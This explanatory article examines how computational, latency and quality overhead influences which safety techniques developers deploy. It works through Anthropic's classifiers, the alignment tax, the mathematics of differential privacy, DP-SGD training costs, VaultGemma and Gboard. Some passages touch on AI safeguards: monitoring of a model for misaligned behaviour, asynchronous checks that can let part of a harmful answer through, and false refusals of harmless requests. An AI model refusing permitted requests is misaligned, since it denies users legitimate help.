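# How Computational and Performance Overhead Affects Which Safety Techniques Developers Deploy

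## What safety techniques cost, and how differential privacy works

Techniques that make software safer, such as filters on a chatbot's answers or random noise in published statistics, usually add overhead, which developers weigh when deciding what to deploy. The AI company Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, meant to stop people from getting weapons instructions out of its Claude models. The first version needed about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

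Overhead is only one possible reason why developers adopt some safeguards over others. Testing this explanation requires a way to measure overhead and a rule for how much of it should stop a developer from using a technique. Differential privacy (DP), a method for publishing facts about a group without exposing its members, is a helpful example because a formula relates the strength of its protection to the accuracy lost, so anyone can calculate that loss on paper.

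### Kinds of overhead

Overhead is the extra computation, delay, memory or lost quality that a protective technique adds to a system. Computation is the easiest of these to price. A second model that reads every conversation needs its own processors, memory and electricity, and Anthropic acknowledges that its first classifiers made its models more expensive to use. Some developers accept a large expense. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every tool-using task that its GPT-6 Astra model performs for outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

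Delay matters even where computing power is plentiful, because a user has to wait for any check that runs before the answer appears. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a policy, is slow for this purpose. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what the Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs it asynchronously, alongside the answer rather than before it. Running it asynchronously shortens the wait, but the user may see part of a harmful answer before the check finishes.

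Other techniques make the product worse. Adding noise makes a published statistic less accurate, and training a language model to behave well can lower its scores on unrelated tasks. Filters cause false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million. These refusals probably fall most heavily on people with legitimate reasons to ask about topics related to a forbidden subject, such as chemistry students.

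Engineers also have to build the safeguard, test it and integrate it with the rest of the product before anyone uses the system, which may delay the release. Unfamiliar techniques take more time and effort. NIST, the US standards agency, called differential privacy "relatively mature" in 2025, but warned that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt and use well. A buyer who cannot tell whether a privacy claim is sound has to pay for expertise first.

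Computation and false refusals rise with traffic, but engineering time mostly does not, so a large developer can spread it over more users than a small one can. Developers can also trade one kind of overhead for another. Anthropic spent months of research reducing the computation its classifiers need, and OpenAI accepts some loss of certainty about each answer so that users don't have to wait. Any single figure for a safeguard's overhead therefore depends on which of these trade-offs the developer has already made.

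### The alignment tax

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, call the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one the alignment tax. Some writers call it the safety tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He used the term for what he loses by insisting on alignment.

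In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Alignment Tax*, markovial and others use "tax" to cover developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. They describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between.

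Christiano distinguishes two responses to a tax in that middle range. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to lower the overhead of aligning the kinds that developers already use. Paying depends on motives and on coordination between rivals, so the researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), places the ability to pay under strategy and policy. Reducing the tax is a research problem, and researchers need to bring it down only to the level that developers will pay.

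*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) divides alignment overhead in a way that is more practical for a developer with a budget and a launch date. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time; he later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The performance tax is whatever the model does worse after alignment. The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time from the end of a model's initial training to a version aligned well enough to release.

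Leike also proposes a common unit for the performance tax. If alignment lowers a model's score on a task, and the model can regain that score by using T% more computation per answer, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but by his definition it should be 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The unit is still useful because it expresses a vague loss of quality as a measurable amount of computation. It doesn't work when no amount of extra computation restores the lost ability, and it leaves out requests that the model refuses.

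Leike's figures for the other two taxes come from OpenAI's early experience. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow instructions, and he roughly guesses that this cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that expense does not depend on the model's size, so it would have been a smaller share of a larger model's budget. The work took about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to produce a fairly good model in three months. Leike warns against assuming the time will keep falling, because more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, for which the infrastructure will not yet exist.

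A technique can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date, and applies them to value learning, the proposal to train advanced AI systems to have human values. The essay rates value learning as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but weak on date, because it would probably take longer to get right than other proposals. A developer in a hurry would therefore reject value learning, though one with more time might not.

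The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the untuned model, according to Leike, because a model that only continues text is awkward to use. How much a tax matters also depends on what the system is for. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers. If the research on a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before tax, even a 1,000% tax would raise the total to only 11%.

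### When a developer deploys a safeguard

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial product in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch model providers. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. He adds that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

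Competition makes the problem worse, but a company with no rivals has it too. It still earns less from a weaker model, hesitates to invest in expensive alignment work, and loses a day's revenue for each day it delays a product that customers would have bought unaligned.

As a simple rule, a developer deploys a safeguard when the benefit it expects for itself exceeds the cost it expects to bear. The benefit may come from preventing harm to the developer, reducing its legal exposure or earning customers' trust. It may also come from new uses, as when a hospital will share its records only under a privacy guarantee.

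A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits may reject a safety technique that would prevent far more harm than it costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a chatbot and spends $100 million a year on computing. A safety classifier would add 10% to that, or $10 million. False refusals would lose the company $2 million of business, and the engineers would cost another $1 million, bringing the total cost to $13 million a year. The classifier would prevent $40 million a year in expected harm from misuse. The company would have borne $4 million of that harm, for example through fraud against its own accounts, and other people would have borne $36 million, many of whom have never used the chatbot. The company also expects the classifier to save it $3 million in lawsuits, keep $2 million of business from customers who value the protection, and win a $1 million contract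 that requires it. The company's own benefit is $10 million, which is less than the cost, so it leaves the classifier out even though the harm prevented would be about three times the cost.

The $36 million affects the company's decision only through the $3 million that victims might recover in court. If outsiders' losses doubled but the lawsuits stayed the same, the company would make the same decision. Economists call such losses externalities, and they are the main reason to expect developers to deploy less protection than the public would want.

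Either of Christiano's responses can reverse the decision. If engineers halve the classifier's computing overhead, its cost falls to $8 million, which is less than the company's own $10 million benefit, so the company deploys it. If a new law instead makes the company liable for a quarter of outsiders' losses, the classifier saves it $9 million in claims instead of $3 million. The company's benefit then rises to $16 million, so it deploys the classifier even at the full $13 million cost.

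The rule has a weakness as an explanation of real decisions, because anyone can make it fit any outcome by inferring the benefit from the decision. OpenAI deployed its monitoring of Astra despite the expense, and one can always answer that it must have expected an even larger benefit. OpenAI says the monitoring gives a broad view of how the model behaves and adds a layer of protection, but it puts no value on these benefits. The rule can be tested only where there is independent evidence of the benefit, such as a statute or a contract, or where the cost changes while the benefit stays the same.

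When a safeguard's overhead is too high, developers can often weaken it instead of dropping it. This is unusually easy to observe with differential privacy, because developers have to choose a number that sets its strength.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm that takes in data about people and releases a result, such as a count, a table or a trained model. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced the core of the definition in 2006 under the name ε-indistinguishability. The algorithm must be randomized, so the same data can produce different outputs. The definition limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any given output.

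The version in general use today has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, states it as follows. Take any two datasets x and x′ that differ only in one person's record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

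Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A person's record can make any result they might fear from the output at most e^ε times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ exchanged, so the record cannot make any result much less likely either.

The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. Suppose an attacker knows every person's record but one and thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining record says "yes". If δ is zero, the output can multiply the odds of "yes" by at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. The attacker's confidence can therefore rise to no more than 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee on its own rules out very little.

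Steinke describes δ as a failure probability: the algorithm may break the ε limit in events whose total probability is no more than δ. He suggests values of a millionth or less for δ and around 1 for ε. Dwork and colleagues give an example that shows why δ has to be so small. An algorithm picks one person at random from a database of n people and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody every time it runs. A meaningful δ must therefore be well below 1/n.

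The guarantee limits what a person's own record gives away, but it does not cover everything that person might call a breach of privacy. If a database shows that smoking is associated with heart disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker whose record was never in it. Dwork and colleagues do not treat this as a violation, because the insurer has learned about smokers in general and would have done so with or without any one person's data.

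### Noise on a simple count

A count can be made differentially private by adding one random number to it. Suppose a town wants to publish how many residents have a certain illness. It counts them, adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, and publishes the sum. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and a single number, the scale, sets its width.

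The right scale for the noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most that one person's record can change it. GovTech Singapore's guide *Applying Differential Privacy* gives the scale as sensitivity divided by ε. One resident can change a count by at most 1, so the scale for a count is 1/ε. With this scale, the density of the noise at a value y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Two datasets that differ in one record have true counts at most 1 apart, and shifting the density curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the inequality in the definition with δ = 0.

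The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale. (The 2006 paper mistakenly gives it as the scale itself; Steinke has the correct value.) At ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 14. Neither figure depends on how many people are in the database, so the same protection can barely affect the accuracy of statistics from a large database but make those from a small one useless.

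| True count | ε | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of the count | Range holding 95% of published values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 27 to 33 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 14 | 47% | 0 to 60 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.005% | 29,997 to 30,003 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.05% | 29,970 to 30,030 |

The town can choose the stronger setting for a count of 30,000 and nobody who uses the figure will notice, but the same setting makes a count of 30 close to worthless. About one time in forty, the published number of patients will be negative. Differential privacy reduces relative accuracy most for small groups and fine detail, so it affects an organisation with hundreds of millions of users far less than a village.

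Splitting a population into many groups does not by itself require much more noise. Dwork and colleagues show that a table that sorts people into separate bins has a sensitivity of 2 no matter how many bins it has, because changing one person's entry takes 1 from one bin and adds 1 to another. If the town divides 30,000 residents among 1,000 neighbourhoods, the noise added to each neighbourhood's count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 at ε = 1. But the average neighbourhood has only 30 people, so the error is about 9%, compared with almost zero for the town-wide total.

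Sums are harder to protect than counts because one person can change a sum a great deal. A single billionaire could add more to a town's total income than everyone else combined, and enough noise to hide the billionaire would obscure the total. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* describes a remedy called contribution bounding, in which the publisher limits how much any one person can affect the result and then adds noise. If the town counts every income above $200,000 as $200,000, the sensitivity of the total is $200,000. At ε = 1, noise on that total shifts the average income of 30,000 people by about $9 and the average of 30 people by about $9,400. The limit also lowers the published average, because it leaves out any income above $200,000. A lower limit reduces the noise but increases this distortion, so the publisher has to balance the two.

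### Composition

People rarely want only one noisy count, and privacy losses add up with each one released. Steinke gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and can see how many employees are being treated for cancer. A single total identifies nobody, but if the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns that person's diagnosis by comparing the two totals.

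Adding independent noise to each total blocks this attack. With ε = 1 for each count, the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2, so a real change of 1 is hard to detect. But an attacker who can repeat the same question can average out the noise. If the system answers 100 times with fresh noise, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.14, which is small enough to reveal the true count.

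The rule for tracking this is called composition. In its basic form, if several algorithms run independently on the same people's data, the total ε is the sum of their separate values. The 100 repeated answers at ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 100, which gives practically no protection. GovTech Singapore describes a real case in which LinkedIn published monthly reports on which employers were hiring most. Each report used ε = 4.8, so three months of reports came to 14.4.

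Composition is why ε is called a "budget". A publisher who wants to keep the total at ε has to divide it among everything it releases, which makes each release less accurate than if it had the whole budget. If k separate counts share the budget equally, each gets ε/k and needs noise of scale k/ε. With ten counts and a total budget of 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14, the same level that made the count of 30 useless. Steinke points out that dividing the budget involves a value judgement, because giving more to one statistic leaves less for another, and the two often have different users.

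Steinke shows that when k counts all depend on the same person and δ = 0, no analysis can prove a total smaller than the sum of the separate ε values. But outputs reach this worst case only when all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 1 in 2^k. An analyst who accepts a small δ can ignore such rare events and prove a much smaller total, which grows roughly with the square root of k when each ε is small. This matters most for algorithms that use the same data thousands of times, such as neural network training.

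Because differential privacy composes, several organisations that hold data on the same people can each publish under it without consulting one another, and the combined release still has a finite ε. Older methods such as removing names offer no such guarantee, because one release can undo the protection of another.

A developer who finds that the noise makes the statistics too inaccurate can gather data on more people, publish fewer statistics or raise ε. More data costs money, and fewer statistics disappoint users. Raising ε has almost no downside for the developer, and readers usually cannot tell its value from the published numbers. It does give the people in the dataset less privacy, but unless a law, a contract or those people's distrust makes that loss affect the developer, it is left out of the developer's calculation, as the $36 million was.

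## What it costs to train a model with differential privacy

A neural network trains on the same data many times, and each pass adds to the privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) presented DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which adds noise during training. Abadi and colleagues rejected adding noise only to the finished model because nobody can tightly bound how much a single example affects it, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD is still the standard method, and most of the overhead of private training comes from how it works.

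### One step of DP-SGD

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each example in the data has a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how changing that parameter would affect the network's error on the example. At each step, ordinary training averages the gradients over a group of examples, called a batch, and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error.

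DP-SGD picks each example for the batch at random, with a small fixed probability. It computes a separate gradient for every example it picked, and if a gradient is longer than a limit C, it clips it, which means scaling it down to length C. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every entry of the sum, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters:

θ_new = θ_old − (η / L) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

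Here θ stands for the parameters, η the step size, L the expected batch size, and gᵢ the gradient of example i, with length ‖gᵢ‖. The last term is the noise, drawn separately for each entry with standard deviation σC. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays the same. One example can therefore change the sum by at most C.

The remaining task is to calculate the total privacy loss. Random selection reduces this loss because an example that is absent from a batch reveals nothing in that step. Abadi and colleagues invented the moments accountant, which puts a tighter bound on the total. For a run of 10,000 steps in which each example has a 1% chance of entering each batch, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier theorem. The tighter analysis gives a much stronger privacy guarantee without reducing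 accuracy or adding computation.

### Time and memory

Ordinary training doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. Graphics processors (GPUs) process a whole batch in parallel and produce only the average gradient, and standard software is designed to work this way. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so at four bytes per entry, each gradient for a model with a billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, and storing them for a batch of 32 examples takes 128 gigabytes. Computing the gradients one at a time uses less memory but gives up the parallelism, which slows training by a factor equal to the batch size, according to *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022).

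Early users of DP-SGD found that it made training much slower. Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2020), in *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, cite one team whose private training ran 10 to 100 times slower than normal, and another whose job went from 12 minutes to 14 hours. They found that most of the delay came from the software. JAX, a numerical computing framework from Google, can apply one operation to many examples at once and compile the whole training step into code tailored to the processor. With JAX, one private pass over the data for an LSTM, a type of text model, took 8.2 seconds, compared with 407 seconds for the best alternative private implementation and 3.6 seconds without privacy. The gain was smaller for an image classifier, which took 7.3 seconds with differential privacy and 1.7 without.

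Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, attacked the memory problem with a technique they called ghost clipping. Clipping requires the length of each gradient but not the gradient itself. In a typical layer of a language model, the length can be calculated from two things the computer already has, the inputs a to the layer and the error signals g that training sends back to it:

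‖gradient‖² = Σ (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t), summed over all pairs of positions s and t in the text

The layer that turns words into numbers in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has about 38 million weights, so each example's gradient for that layer has 38 million entries. For a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the products in the formula fill two tables with about 2 million entries in total. After computing the gradients' lengths, the computer goes backwards through the network a second time with each example's error scaled by the factor that clips its gradient, which yields the sum of the clipped gradients. The second pass takes extra time, but the technique uses less memory. Li and colleagues found it three times as memory-efficient as Opacus, a widely used DP library, and they could train the large version of GPT-2 on a 24-gigabyte GPU where both Opacus and a JAX implementation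 ran out of memory.

Later measurements also show that the slowdown is now modest with good software. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, 2024) found that private training was 2.6 to 8 times slower with plain Opacus, had roughly half that slowdown with efficient methods such as ghost clipping, and was only about 1.2 times slower with JAX. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to about 100 million parameters on a single consumer GPU. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, ran at 62–75% of their normal speed, and image networks at 41–50%. Opacus was still more than 10 times slower than non-private training in some tests.

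Correctness is also an engineering problem. A bug in ordinary training usually shows up as a worse model, but McKenna, Andrew and colleagues warn that a bug in the privacy code can make the model better, because it lets through information that the noise should have hidden. They think that even checking ghost clipping code takes expertise. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) adds that efficient clipping methods typically assume that the gradient's length can be calculated from separate groups of parameters, which causes problems for models that use the same weights in two places.

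Picking examples independently at random for every batch is slower than shuffling the data and reading it in order, which is what most training systems do. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) describes a common practice of shuffling the data but reporting an ε that assumes independent random picks, although the real privacy loss from shuffling can be significantly higher. Developers who do this save engineering time but report a privacy guarantee that their analysis doesn't support.

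### Lost accuracy and large batches

Clipping and noise harm the model however fast the code runs. Abadi and colleagues describe a tradeoff in choosing C, the maximum length allowed for each gradient. If C is too small, the clipped gradients may add up to a step in the wrong direction. If it is too large, training adds more noise, because the noise is scaled to C. They suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

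Their results show how much the loss depends on the task. A network that recognises handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without DP, and 97%, 95% and 90% at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and to 67% at ε = 2, even though they had already trained part of the network on similar photographs that they treated as public. Better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, have not closed the gap. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), a private version of the recent Muon optimizer performed about as well as DP-SGD or slightly better on CIFAR-10 at most privacy levels.

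Noise is a bigger problem for large models because training adds it to every entry of the gradient. With p parameters, the total length of the noise is about σC√p, or roughly 31,600C for a billion parameters and σ = 1. A batch of 1,000 gradients, each clipped to length at most C, can add up to at most 1,000C, so the noise would be more than 30 times as long as the largest possible signal. With a batch of 500,000, the signal could be up to about 16 times as long as the noise, but in practice it is much shorter because the gradients point in different directions.

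Private training needs very large batches because the noise is added once per batch, however many examples the batch contains, so a larger batch dilutes it. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps and a fixed ε, larger batches almost always gave better models. Each step then has to process more examples, so even a perfectly efficient implementation of DP-SGD uses far more computation than ordinary training. Larger batches also make each example more likely to be picked, which uses up the privacy budget faster, so without more data the benefit eventually runs out.

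### Scaling laws for private language models

Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict how well a large model will perform and how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed scaling laws for training with DP. They trained versions of BERT, an older Google language model, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They then estimated the outcome for other combinations of model size, batch size, number of steps, amount of data and ε.

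For a given amount of computation, the best private model was at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. At 10²² arithmetic operations, it had about 100 million parameters, while the usual scaling laws give about 10 billion. At ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of text per parameter, compared with the standard 20 for ordinary training.

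More computing power reduces a privately trained model's error only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and a privacy budget of ε = 1, the error stopped falling at about 10²⁰ operations and a model size of 114 million parameters. To reduce it further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee.

Loosening the privacy guarantee by raising ε gives diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computation. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone who wants to know whether a person's data was used, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to that at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training. But McKenna, Huang and colleagues estimate that their recommended settings need 5 to 100 times less computation than typical choices for similar quality and privacy.

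In one example, a private model with a billion parameters would ideally need data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. For comparison, published advice for ordinary training suggests about 2 billion examples for a model of about 20 billion parameters. Few organisations have text from a billion people, and a billion parameters is small for a language model.

### VaultGemma

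Google used these laws to train VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained with DP from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes the computing resources this took in unusual detail. The model has about a billion parameters and used the same 13 trillion tokens of text as Google's non-private Gemma 2 models. Google trained it for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own AI chips, with an expected batch size of 517,989 examples. The team limited each example to 1,024 tokens to make room for such large batches.

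Those figures imply that VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, and it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The final error was within 1% of what the scaling laws predicted, so the laws seem to hold for a modern model as well as for BERT.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The training data contain almost 13 billion such sequences, so VaultGemma could meet a low ε without text from a billion different people. Someone whose writing appears in a hundred sequences has much weaker protection than ε and δ would imply. Repeated text is also less protected, because the training mixture could include one document up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. In a post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha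 and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They say that protecting each user would be better where the data can be matched to users.

The report compares VaultGemma with Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and with GPT-2. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, lists the same seven tests. All scores are percentages.

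| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
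| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private ones from "roughly five years ago". GPT-2, the older model in the comparison, came out in 2019, so the gap is closer to six years. On five of the six tests with scores for both models, VaultGemma is slightly ahead of GPT-2 on three and behind on two. On the sixth, ARC-C, VaultGemma scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-2's score is strangely high, above even Gemma 3's, and may not be comparable.

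The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates the effect of DP a little, because VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. The largest loss is in factual recall, where VaultGemma gets less than a third of Gemma 3's score. Some of that loss is unavoidable with DP, because a model that must not depend on any single passage cannot learn a fact that appears in only one, whether it concerns somebody's phone number or an obscure battle.

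In return, VaultGemma leaks much less of its training data. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from that data and checked whether it would produce the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model repeated some of its training text. But the rate of repetition had already fallen from one Gemma generation to the next because of other changes to training. A developer who mainly wants to avoid embarrassing leaks can therefore get part of the benefit without the overhead of DP.

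VaultGemma is still the usual reference point for DP language models. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP, and Google DeepMind offers it at that size on its *VaultGemma* page. The most recent comparison, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), measured the share of each model's output that was factually correct. On AI topics, Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%, VaultGemma 43.2% and GPT-2 27.7%. On science, Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%, VaultGemma 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%. VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 on AI may be partly due to newer training data, since GPT-2 predates most current knowledge of the subject. On science the two models scored almost the same, which fits the estimate of a five-year gap.

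### Whether leading models use it

*VaultGemma* describes the other Gemma models as "non-DP versions", which is direct evidence that Google trained them without differential privacy. According to the model card, VaultGemma was, to Google's knowledge, the largest and best-performing open model pretrained with a formal DP guarantee when it was released. If that is right, no developer of a larger open model had publicly claimed such a guarantee.

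It is harder to tell whether closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini were trained with DP. Developers publish system cards that describe how they trained and tested a model, but a model may have been trained with DP even if its card doesn't mention it. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues disclose that Google has used DP internally to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, but they don't name the models. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or dataset. A commercial product could easily include a model fine-tuned in this way without its users knowing.

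DP in the main training run is much less likely. Going by the scaling laws, a developer who trained a leading model from scratch at a single-digit ε would fall far behind its competitors. But this low likelihood is inferred from DP's overhead, so it would be circular to use it as proof that overhead keeps developers from using DP.

The history of the slowdown is better evidence because the slowdown shrank over time. By 2020, Subramani and colleagues had removed most of the delay for several kinds of network, and Google, which maintains JAX, had the fast software in-house. Google still trained its main Gemma models without DP, so slow code was probably not what stopped it. DP still reduced quality and required huge batches, and it was unclear what Google would gain from a guarantee that few customers had asked for.

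### Why a phone keyboard could bear the cost

Google did adopt DP for Gboard, its phone keyboard app, which uses language models to suggest the next word. These models learn from what people type, including their private messages. Google first tried to protect this data with federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own text and sends back only the changes to the parameters. But Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered the words users had typed from these changes with high accuracy, and could often put them back in order. Adding noise on each phone did not stop the attack.

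Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that by 2023 Google had trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard models with formal DP guarantees, including every neural network that predicts the next word. Google used DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD whose noise is correlated from one step to the next. DP-FTRL doesn't require the server to choose phones uniformly at random, which would be impractical when phones are only available some of the time.

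They state the guarantee in a different unit, ρ, with values between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives an ε between about 4.5 and 15.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees are numerically weaker than VaultGemma's, and people disagree about whether values at the upper end give meaningful protection. But in federated training the guarantee usually covers everything one user's phone contributes, which is far more than a single passage of text.

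Xu and colleagues describe the models as "high utility". Google's subsequent decision to require DP for all future launches of neural language models in Gboard is stronger evidence of their quality. Google would hardly have made that commitment for such a widely used product if it had seen suggestions get noticeably worse.

DP added less overhead here than it would for a general-purpose model, for several reasons. Keyboard models are tiny. Li and colleagues mention an early private keyboard model with 1.35 million parameters, trained on data from more than 700,000 users at ε = 4.6. By the square-root rule, the noise vector added to a model that size is only about a twenty-seventh as long as the one added to a billion-parameter model. The scaling laws favor smaller models under DP, but a keyboard model has to be small anyway to run on a phone, so Google gave up little by keeping it small.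 Gboard's huge number of users dilutes the noise, and their phones do much of the computing. Predicting the next word also depends on common phrases, which a model can still learn under DP, and hardly at all on the rare facts that DP keeps it from learning.

Google's overhead was engineering time. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-year effort that combined research with product changes. For features that rely on larger generative models, Zhang and colleagues expected a bigger role for trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into.

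### Fine-tuning and the problem of public data

Gboard's models also had the advantage that Google first trained them on public text. Many researchers think this is the general solution to DP's overhead. A developer trains a model on public data without DP, then applies DP only when fine-tuning it on the sensitive data. By then the model has learned the language, so it has much less to learn from the noisy gradients.

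Li and colleagues made the best-known case for fine-tuning existing language models with DP. They used datasets of tens to hundreds of thousands of examples, far fewer than training from scratch would need. RoBERTa-large, a model descended from BERT, reached 86.4% accuracy at ε = 3 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In another experiment, people rated a chatbot's replies 3.09 out of 5 with DP at ε = 8 and 3.26 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Larger models also did better than small ones, even though the noise grows with the number of parameters. The 2023 survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* describes the losses in such work as "only modest drops in utility".

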